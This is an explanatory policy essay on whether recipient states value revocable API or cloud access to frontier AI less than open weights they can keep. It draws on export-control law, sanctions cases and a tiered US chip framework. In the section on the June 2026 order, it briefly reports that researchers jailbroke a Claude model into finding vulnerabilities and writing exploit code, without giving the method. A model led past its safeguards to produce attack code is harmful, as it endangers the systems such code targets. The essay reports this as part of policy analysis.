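# Revocable API and cloud access or irrevocable open weights: how recipient states weigh the choice in an AI bargain

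## What is the difference between access that can be withdrawn and weights that cannot?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China account for about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems and for all fifty of the top-ranked models. Supplier states are those whose companies provide the models, chips or data centres. Nearly all other states are recipient states, which get advanced AI mainly from abroad. The terms of supply matter most to developing countries because they have the least prospect of training a frontier model themselves.

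A recipient state can use a foreign model as a service on someone else's computers, or it can download a model and run it. The best models usually come only as a service, which someone else can switch off. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, though it is usually somewhat weaker.

### Weights, and two ways to use them

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Engineers call this inference, and anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can do it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which a few ordinary disks can hold. Running the model would take 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips,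 with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to load the weights.

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program send requests to another. Suppose a health ministry uses a foreign model through an API to summarise reports from rural clinics. The ministry's software sends each report over the internet with a secret code that identifies the ministry's account. The provider's servers check the account, and may also check which country the request comes from and screen the text for forbidden uses. If the request passes, the provider runs the model on its own servers and sends back the summary. The weights never reach the ministry, and the ministry needs the provider's permission again for the next report.

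If the ministry downloads the weights instead, its dealings with the developer can end there. It processes the reports on its own servers and has no account for an outsider to check. A developer who hosts a model can monitor use, limit the number of requests, revoke access, update safeguards or retire the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise write in the *International AI Safety Report* that a developer cannot recall weights once they are released. Downloading also has a disadvantage for the user, because a host can repair a flaw for all its customers at once, while the developer of a downloaded model can only publish a repair and hope that people install it.

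Open weights are weights that anyone may download and run on their own machines. They differ from open source because the developer may keep the training code and data private and may attach conditions to the licence, as Meta does with its Llama models. Such conditions can give the developer a claim in court, but they do not let it shut off copies that have already been downloaded.

### Five arrangements

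Bengio and colleagues rank models by how much the developer releases, from those outsiders cannot access at all, through those available by API, to those whose weights, data and code are all public. A recipient state also has to consider whose computers the model runs on. Many states rely on cloud access, which means using models on rented computers that are in another country or controlled by a foreign company. These two factors combine into five common arrangements. Each cell of the table shows how quickly the party named at the top of its column could stop the state's use of the model.

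| Arrangement | Model provider | Provider's government | Cloud host | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through the provider's API | At once | Within hours or days, by an order to the provider | At once, if the provider rents its servers | No direct hold |
| Closed model through a rented foreign cloud | At once | Within hours or days, by an order to the provider | At once, by its own choice or its government's | No direct hold |
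| Closed model installed in the country, vendor holding the keys | When the current key runs out | The same, by an order to the vendor | No host | Over years, by refusing new chips and repairs |
| Open weights on a foreign cloud | Cannot | Cannot, unless it also governs the host | At once, though the state can take its copy elsewhere | No direct hold |
| Open weights on the state's own machines | Cannot | Cannot stop the copy | No host | Over years, by refusing new chips and repairs |

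API access has been withdrawn this quickly before. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a letter from the US Commerce Department reached Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, and the company suspended two of its models for all customers the same day. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses using those models through the major cloud platforms lost them at the same time, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier. Using a cloud host adds a party that can refuse service without removing any of the others.

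A closed model may still be revocable when it is installed on machines inside the country and the data never leave. The vendor can encrypt the weights so that they run only with a key it issues and renews. If the vendor stops renewing the key, the model stops when the current key expires. Depending on the contract, that could take minutes if the system has to check in constantly, or perhaps a year if each key lasts that long. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports a consistent finding from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that "sovereign AI" offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often give a country more control over location and jurisdiction, but not over the underlying technology. The finding concerns such offers in general and does not single out vendor-held keys.

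A state that runs open weights on a foreign cloud no longer depends on the model's developer, but it still depends on the cloud provider. Governments have begun to pay attention to these providers. A US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Most developing countries are not on that list, but the rule makes a data centre's supply of chips depend on who its customers are, and the US government could add countries to the list. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* examines a US bill whose definition of cloud services includes any managed service for training or operating an AI model. IAPS argues that, depending on the final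 drafting, the bill could also let the government control access to models.

That leaves open weights on the state's own machines, where no outsider can stop the copy from running. Outsiders can still restrict the hardware it needs, and the same November rule extended licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The state must also have the file already, because hosting sites can take a model down. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep lawfully obtained weights, and the capacity to run them, instead of relying on a download link to stay up.

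Revocability comes in degrees. It depends on who can end the arrangement, how much time the state would have to react, and how much the state would lose, since a supplier need not withdraw everything. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) lists changes in pricing, terms of service and permitted uses alongside the loss of access itself. If a provider triples its price, a poor ministry may no longer be able to afford the service, even though the provider has not cut it off.

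The risk of losing access also depends on whether a state needs all of its suppliers or only one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model provider and a cloud host each have a 5 per cent chance of stopping service in a given year, independently of one another. A state that needs both has just under a 10 per cent chance of losing its model (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). If the state instead has two complete services with the same individual risk, and either would be enough, the chance of losing both in the same year is a quarter of one per cent (0.05 × 0.05). The Korea Times (2026) carries a similar argument, that a government able to switch between several frontier models has little to fear from losing any one of them. But the low figure depends on the failures being independent, and two American providers answer to the same Commerce Department. Buying from both protects a state in a dispute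 with one company but does little to protect it in a dispute with Washington.

### Export licences and sanctions

Governments have two main legal tools for stopping a company from serving a foreign customer. One is the export licence, which is government permission to send or release a controlled item to a foreign person or country. In the United States, a company checks whether the combination of item, destination, buyer and intended use requires a licence. If it does, the company applies to the Commerce Department, which can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter. Just Security describes these "is-informed" letters as a fairly regular way of controlling sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can also count as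 an export.

Export controls developed around the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, according to Tech Policy Press. An API request does not obviously transfer one. The Commerce Department had consistently held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic nonetheless treated API access as a controlled "release", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Open weights start from a stronger legal position. The export regulations contain an exception for widely disseminated software, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises as a possible defence for Anthropic. On its face, the exception fits a file that anyone may download much better than it fits a paid service.

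A government imposes sanctions by naming a country, company or person and forbidding its own citizens and firms to deal with them, often regardless of the product. In the United States, the Treasury administers most sanctions. Sanctions can block even a chatbot subscription with no military value because of who is buying it. A recipient state usually faces sanctions after a political dispute, whereas export controls can apply to a friendly state merely because a model has become too capable.

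Outsiders cannot always tell which of the two is at work, or whether either is. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*). This is not a list of sanctioned countries, though it resembles one. The United States had no general embargo on trade with China, and companies choose their markets for their own reasons.

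### Why the form of access matters to a bargain

An access bargain is an agreement in which states accept limits or inspections on AI in return for a share in its benefits. An earlier nuclear example is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain the spread of weapons. Dennis and colleagues explain why something similar might work for AI. All states may gain if everyone follows common safety standards, but each has some incentive to ignore them, especially if it fears they will hold back its own industry. Reserving benefits for participants gives states a reason to comply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise treats the sharing of AI resources as a way to draw in states far from the frontier. It also describes a proposed international body that would certify states' compliance and require certified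 states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

API access suits a supplier that wants such a bargain to hold, because the supplier provides it over time and can cut it off if the recipient breaks the rules. Published weights serve this purpose badly, because a state that refuses to sign can download them too. A supplier could instead give a closed model's weights only to signatories, but it would then have handed over the full benefit at the start and would have little leverage over those states afterwards.

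The provider's power to withdraw access is a risk for the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could renege on commitments to share benefits, and that countries which had planned around those benefits could end up more vulnerable than before. A recipient that has accepted inspections or given up a domestic programme cannot easily undo those concessions when the provider cuts off API access.

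The argument under test is that recipient states will discount access that someone else can cut off, and may prefer a weaker model that they can download and keep. Versions of this argument are easy to find. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) holds that governments need open-weight models "that cannot be withdrawn by vendor policy", rather than a better-behaved vendor.

Hardly anyone would deny that a state should value revocable access a little less than the same access made permanent. But states are seldom offered that choice, because the permanent model is usually a different and weaker one. The designers of a bargain need to know whether states value revocable access so much less that they would pass up the better model or refuse to sign in return for it. The contrast between promises and possessions does not establish how large the difference in value is.

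The most suggestive evidence of how much this difference matters comes from satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put at tens of billions of dollars. They conclude that assurances from a single controlling state are never fully credible, even among allies. The case shows that the mere possibility of denial can lead states to spend a great deal on alternatives, but these were three of the richest and best-armed powers in the world, and they could afford to build them. Europeans also kept using GPS after Galileo became available, and their phones use both systems.

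Recipient states may well treat AI the same way. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that countries will combine assured access to foreign models with domestic capacity, some of it built on modified open-source models, in case that access fails. If so, the discount will show up more in how much a state spends on a backup model than in which model its ministries use day to day.

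## How has access been cut off in practice?

How useful a backup model is depends on how often suppliers cut off access and for how long. The public record contains only one case, in June 2026, of a supplier state forcing a frontier AI model out of service while customers abroad were using it. The other cases mostly concern email, code storage and ordinary cloud software, but many of the same companies and laws now govern access to AI.

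### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable went on general sale with heavy safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

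On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. The order covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, as Reuters reported in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he gave Anthropic no details.

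Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, including Americans, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It kept its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), so a foreign ministry that had been using Fable could switch to an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8. Few organisations can have built much on Fable in the three days it had been on sale, so the episode is a rather mild test of how a cut-off affects users.

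The two sides still disagree about how serious the flaw was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the jailbreak as a route to a usable cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the findings minor. It later ran the one exploit on other models, and every other model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, switching off Fable denied a foreign intelligence service very little.

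Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risk. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary export licence applications. A recipient state's supporters in the State Department may therefore have no chance to object before the state loses access to a model.

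Access returned in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of named organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement, for Mythos only, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Close allies had to wait. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had lost both models while evaluating them, and allied leaders discussed the matter at that month's G7 summit.

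The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also stops more harmless coding requests, so the restored model is slightly more restrictive than before.

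One customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its developers included Canadians working from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", which is doubtful because the model was three days old and the supplier's other models still worked. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

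On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request rather than under an order, limited the release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The White House cleared a general release after technical tests, and OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. This should count as a delay rather than a cut-off, because nobody lost a service they already had. But it shows that officials can hold back a model without using any legal power that a customer could challenge.

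They may not need to use such powers often. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government. The administration reportedly completed the rules for that process in August and declined to publish them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the process is voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning advocacy group critical of the administration, but OpenAI's conduct two weeks after the Anthropic order is consistent with that conclusion.

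A company can also withhold access on its own initiative. Anthropic had let the UK institute test earlier models before release, but did not do so with Mythos 5.1, which it launched in September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* could not establish why. British officials reportedly saw a protectionist trend, although the institute had just tested OpenAI's newest model.

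### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick's letter treated answering a foreigner's question as an export. According to Mayer Brown, it cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used this country-specific rule to restrict all foreigners, and Mayer Brown finds no precedent for doing so.

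The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Cloud companies built their businesses on those opinions, which were still on the department's website when the letter went out. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule, in which the department explained that potential access alone does not "release" a technology because it reveals nothing about the technology; Fable's users see only its answers.

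There are two decent replies on the government's behalf. The first is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. If enough answers let someone rebuild much of the model, access begins to look like a slow transfer of the model itself. But Harvard Law Review points out that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, and that the regulations still exclude that version from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States.

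Rozenshtein raises the other reply, that individual answers might be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. This seems the better argument, because a person who receives working attack code has clearly received something. But it covers only some answers, and a summary of a clinic's reports would not be one of them. It would justify stopping a model from writing attack code for foreigners, but it would justify a total ban only if the model's filters could not be trusted to block such code.

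Congress had meanwhile been working on the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle part of the question by letting the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where a separate Senate version had been waiting since December. The bill is aimed mainly at foreign companies that rent advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. IAPS wants the Senate version to define cloud infrastructure more broadly.

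Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power in June. That inference is weaker than it looks, because legislators often write down an existing power to end an argument about it, and the bill's Senate sponsors say only that current law does not "explicitly address" remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The old advisory opinions are better evidence. If the bill becomes law, though, those opinions will protect cloud customers much less, because the department could write new rules for remote use of anything it already controls.

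Even a strong legal objection would have done little for a foreign user in June. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours. An American company filed the only lawsuit, eleven days later, and the case ended before a ruling. The speed of the episode matters to any recipient state that expects American courts to keep its service running.

### Older cases, sorted by cause

Of these cases, only the June order rests on export control. Most of the others began with sanctions or a company's own rules. In some, the company went further than the law required, which lawyers call over-compliance.

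| Case | Who lost what | Main cause | Warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, July 2019 | Users in Iran, Syria and Crimea lost private code stores and paid features | US sanctions | Little or none | Iran regained full service after about 17 months |
| Adobe, October 2019 | Everyone in Venezuela was to lose design software | Over-compliance with US sanctions | Three weeks | Adobe reversed course on the day of the deadline |
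| Cloud companies in Russia, from March 2022 | New customers first, many existing ones in 2024 | Company policy, later sanctions | From days to two years | Open-ended |
| OpenAI, July 2024 | Developers using its API from China | Company policy | Two weeks | Open-ended |
| International Criminal Court, 2025 | The chief prosecutor lost his work email | US sanctions | Disputed | He moved to a Swiss provider |
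| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | An Indian oil refiner lost email and Teams | EU sanctions, arguably over-compliance | None | Microsoft restored service in about eight days |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Companies under Chinese control, wherever they are | Company policy | None | Open-ended |
| Microsoft and Israel, September 2025 | A unit of the defence ministry lost some cloud and AI services | Company policy | A public review of several weeks | Open-ended |

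In 2019 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in territories under broad American sanctions. Thousands of ordinary developers could no longer open their private projects, though public projects stayed available. Developers who relied on the website alone fared much worse than those with up-to-date copies on their own machines, who kept their work because the underlying software stores a project's complete history in every copy. In January 2021 GitHub obtained a licence from the US Treasury to serve Iran fully.

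Russia is the largest case, and its access was cut off gradually. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Amazon, Microsoft and Google stopped selling cloud services to new customers there, but many existing customers kept their access. In March 2024 Microsoft told Russian companies that it would suspend dozens of cloud products, because the European Union had banned the supply of business management software. The US Treasury announced its own ban on certain cloud services that June. Many Russian companies therefore had two years to find replacements, even though Russia was at war and under some of the heaviest sanctions ever imposed on a large economy.

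European officials most often mention the case of the International Criminal Court, though its facts are still in dispute. President Trump sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025 after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court.

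Microsoft executive Hugh Milward went further in February 2026, telling a British parliamentary committee that disconnecting Khan had been the court's decision, "not Microsoft's" (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later asked to correct that evidence as inaccurate. By then, according to *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026), reporters had found that the company had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose its service entirely. On that account both versions are partly true, because the court disconnected Khan itself but did so under Microsoft's threat.

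The court as an institution kept its Microsoft services, and the sanctions have not stopped its investigations. But its staff backed up evidence in case Microsoft withdrew those services, and in October 2025 the court confirmed it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public company. The sanctions also affect personal services. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, immediately lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her, according to an Associated Press story on WOKV. In August 2026 the United States added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, to the sanctions list, as Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026) reports.

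The Nayara Energy case matters more to developing states because it shows foreign sanctions disrupting a company in a country that had not agreed to them. Nayara runs a very large refinery in western India, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft, an American company, suspended the refiner's email and its Teams accounts in India. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services within about two days.

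Whether this was over-compliance depends on which part of Microsoft supplied the service, since the company's European subsidiaries must obey European sanctions. Microsoft resumed service once an Indian court was involved, even though the European Union had not taken Nayara off its sanctions list in those eight days, which suggests that Microsoft had some discretion.

In August 2019, a US order blocked dealings with Venezuela's government. Adobe took this as a reason to close all accounts in the country, including those of designers and students. It announced the closures in early October but dropped the plan three weeks later, when the US government gave it a licence.

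Companies over-comply because they risk far more by breaching sanctions than by wrongly refusing a customer. Anyone who breaches the sanctions on the court's officials risks up to twenty years in prison and a million-dollar fine, JusticeInfo notes, while a company that wrongly refuses a customer usually loses only that customer. Suppose a ministry's account brings a cloud company $20,000 a year in profit, and the company's lawyers see a 3 per cent chance each year that serving the ministry will lead to a million-dollar fine. The expected fine is $30,000 a year, so the company closes the account. A customer worth $2 million a year would keep its service at the same legal risk. Companies therefore lose the least money by dropping small and poor states, which is probably what should worry those states most in the record so far.

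### When the company makes the rule

China had never been on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but many Chinese developers reached the API through servers elsewhere. In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed them that it would begin blocking such traffic on 9 July, though no government had publicly ordered it to. Within days, Chinese AI companies offered free credits and help with switching, and Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through its own cloud. The block was a nuisance to China, which had domestic suppliers ready to step in, but most developing countries have no such suppliers.

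Anthropic's rule of September 2025 reaches further because it depends on ownership rather than location. It bars any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places Anthropic does not serve, of which China is the most important. A telephone company in Africa or Southeast Asia that is majority-owned by a Chinese firm would be barred even if its host country had excellent relations with Washington. Anthropic gave security as its main reason, including the worry that Chinese law could force such companies to hand over data or help the Chinese state.

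In the Israeli case, Microsoft itself decided to withdraw AI services from part of a government. Microsoft says its standard terms prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. After newspapers reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian telephone calls on Microsoft's cloud, the company reviewed its own business records and in September 2025 disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Defence ministries elsewhere will have noticed that a vendor can enforce its terms of service against a paying government, even one closely allied with the vendor's own.

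Chavez gives another example from the war in Ukraine, where SpaceX chose, without an American order, to limit how Ukraine could use Starlink. He treats a provider's discretion as a separate risk, which a customer can reduce with a good contract and an easy way to leave. A contract cannot protect the customer in the same way against sanctions or export controls, because the provider must obey the law first.

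### How often should a state expect it?

Few cut-offs are on record, although more than a billion people use the technology. Chavez proposes new limits on American power but still calls such cut-offs rare. There is no public record of a developing state's government losing access to a frontier model because a supplier state singled it out. The interruptions in June 2026 and at Nayara lasted less than three weeks, and Adobe's closure never took effect. The United States has also softened cut-offs before. Chavez mentions the licences that let the Chinese company Huawei keep existing networks running after the United States had restricted its supplies.

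Suppliers also have a commercial reason for restraint. Milward told the British committee that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not be in business for long. His argument is persuasive for voluntary cut-offs, but suppliers did not act willingly in most of the serious cases. It also helps explain why companies push hard to get service restored, as Anthropic did in June.

The quick reversals offer limited reassurance because each depended on a company or government changing its mind. The users who regained service fastest also had considerable leverage. They were either the whole customer base of a leading AI company or a refinery that India needed to keep running. Iranian programmers, by contrast, waited a year and a half.

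These cases cannot be turned into a yearly probability with any precision, so a planner who picks a single figure is mostly guessing. On the narrowest definition, a supplier state forcing a frontier model out of service worldwide, there has been one case in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, which suggests a rate of one every four years. But if such events arrive at random and at a steady rate, a single event in four years is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with anything from about one event in 160 years to nearly three every two years.

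The range widens further depending on what counts as losing access. Suppose 180 states had access to American models throughout those four years, for a total of 720 years of access. Customers in all 180 lost Fable in June 2026, so a state's chance of losing a model in a given year was 25 per cent. If only states that Washington singled out count, there were no cases, and a common rule of thumb for zero cases puts the yearly chance below half a per cent (3 ÷ 720). That rule assumes that states lose access independently of one another, but the June order affected all 180 on the same evening.

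The rate of cutoffs has also been uneven. Before June 2026 the Commerce Department had never used export controls to take a working model off the market, and its bureau now tells Congress that it has the tools to limit others. Earlier years may therefore be a poor guide to what happens next. The record is also incomplete, because the government's letters to companies are private and reporters rarely notice when a cautious lawyer closes a small customer's account. Threats are even harder to trace. If reporters had not pursued the story of Khan's email, the public record would show only that a court had changed one employee's account.

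A state can learn more from the circumstances of these cases than from their number. Nearly everyone who lost a service for long was under sanctions, lived in a country under sanctions, or had ties to China. The main exception was in June 2026, when access to the newest model was cut off because of its capabilities, while older models stayed available. A health ministry in Ghana that uses a year-old American model to summarise clinic reports meets none of these conditions today. Its risk would rise sharply if Ghana's government fell out with Washington, or if the ministry came to depend on the newest model in the month it was released.

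## What have tiered country rules taught states about their standing?

In January 2025 the US government ranked the world's countries in a regulation called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The ranking gave governments such as Ghana's a written indication of how far Washington trusted them, which is otherwise hard to judge. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes earlier chip controls as a fairly simple line around China and a few other countries. The new regulation set out who could import advanced chips, how many they could have and where they could put them. It also restricted the weights of the most powerful closed models.

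The Commerce Department never enforced the framework and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. The text still shows in unusual detail what the United States was prepared to offer countries that do not build frontier AI, and the withdrawal shows that such an offer can be short-lived.

### Three tiers

The Biden administration issued the framework on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorts countries into three groups that commentators soon called tiers.

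The top tier was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and no country in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The department would normally refuse to license advanced chips for them. About 120 countries were in the middle tier, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). Poland, a NATO ally, was in that tier with Brazil, Malaysia and Ghana.

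The department considered where a company was based as well as where the chips would go. If a Chinese company wanted chips for a data centre in France, it would treat the application much as if the chips were going to China.

### How many chips a country could have

US export rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so dividing a limit by 15,800 converts it into H100s. The framework required a licence for advanced data-centre chips going anywhere in the world, then offered several ways to satisfy or avoid that requirement. Companies in the top tier could mostly import chips without a licence. Everyone else outside the bottom tier had a numerical limit.

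| Who the limit applied to | TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 in total | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country after giving Washington assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
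| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The low-volume exception in the top row required little more than a signed certificate from the buyer and a report from the seller. One year's allowance of chips would have held 48 copies of Kimi K3, enough for a backup model. But the limit applied to the ultimate owner of the chips, so all of a government's ministries might have counted as a single buyer.

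Anyone in a middle-tier country who wanted more chips needed a licence. The department would presume in favour of granting it until the country had received the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, and would refuse after that. Chips installed before 2025 did not count towards this limit. A government could raise the limit, up to double, by giving assurances to the United States.

Large data-centre operators could avoid the country cap if the department vetted them in advance as "validated end users". A company from a top-tier country could apply for universal status and build almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. It could put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one lower-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

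A company from a middle-tier country could apply for national status, one country at a time. It had to give up Chinese suppliers of advanced chips and networking equipment, report its customers to Washington twice a year, and meet American security standards, including a ban on windows in server rooms. Its government also needed an arrangement with the United States, and the company could lose its status if either side ended that arrangement.

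If a country met the conditions, its approved national operator could therefore end up with more than six times the country cap of 50,000 H100s. This was close to the kind of access bargain described earlier, since the country received chips in return for accepting inspections and breaking with Chinese suppliers. But the United States wrote all the terms and could change them without consulting anyone.

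### Closed weights restricted, open weights free

The framework also created a new category of controlled technology, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), it covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A developer would need a licence to send such weights abroad, and the department would presume against granting one if the recipient was headquartered outside the top tier.

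Open weights were exempt, and the text says that none of its conditions for approved operators should prevent a developer from publishing a model on purpose. The control on closed models was meant to cover only those trained with more computing than a closed model needed to match the best open one. If the best open model was as capable as a closed model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, the threshold would rise to that figure, and the department would no longer control a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26.

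The best open model would thus have been roughly the best model a ministry in Brazil could expect to hold. The ministry could still use better ones as a service. Under the text, approved operators could continue to offer API access and rent out computers for running models unless the department put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. A closed model could even run inside Brazil if a company from a top-tier country owned or operated the data centre and met the security rules.

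Under the framework, middle-tier states would have faced the same choice they already faced in the market, between remote access to a stronger closed model and a weaker open model whose weights they could keep. The choice would also have been harder to avoid, because a friendly developer could no longer have simply sold a ministry the weights of a closed model.

The passage about API access turned out to offer little protection. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was technically consistent with the framework's wording, since it also covered models running on American computers. But a state that had read the passage as a promise of continued access would have been disappointed.

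### Eighteen months of waiting

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 30 January, the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised them to start preparing, because the concerns behind the framework would continue to motivate the new Trump administration. Those concerns did persist, but the administration did not keep the rule.

In May the department announced that it would not enforce the framework. It promised to rescind the regulation formally and issue a replacement later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). It did neither for eighteen months. During that time the regulations still required a licence to send an H100 to Malaysia, although the department had said it would not enforce that requirement.

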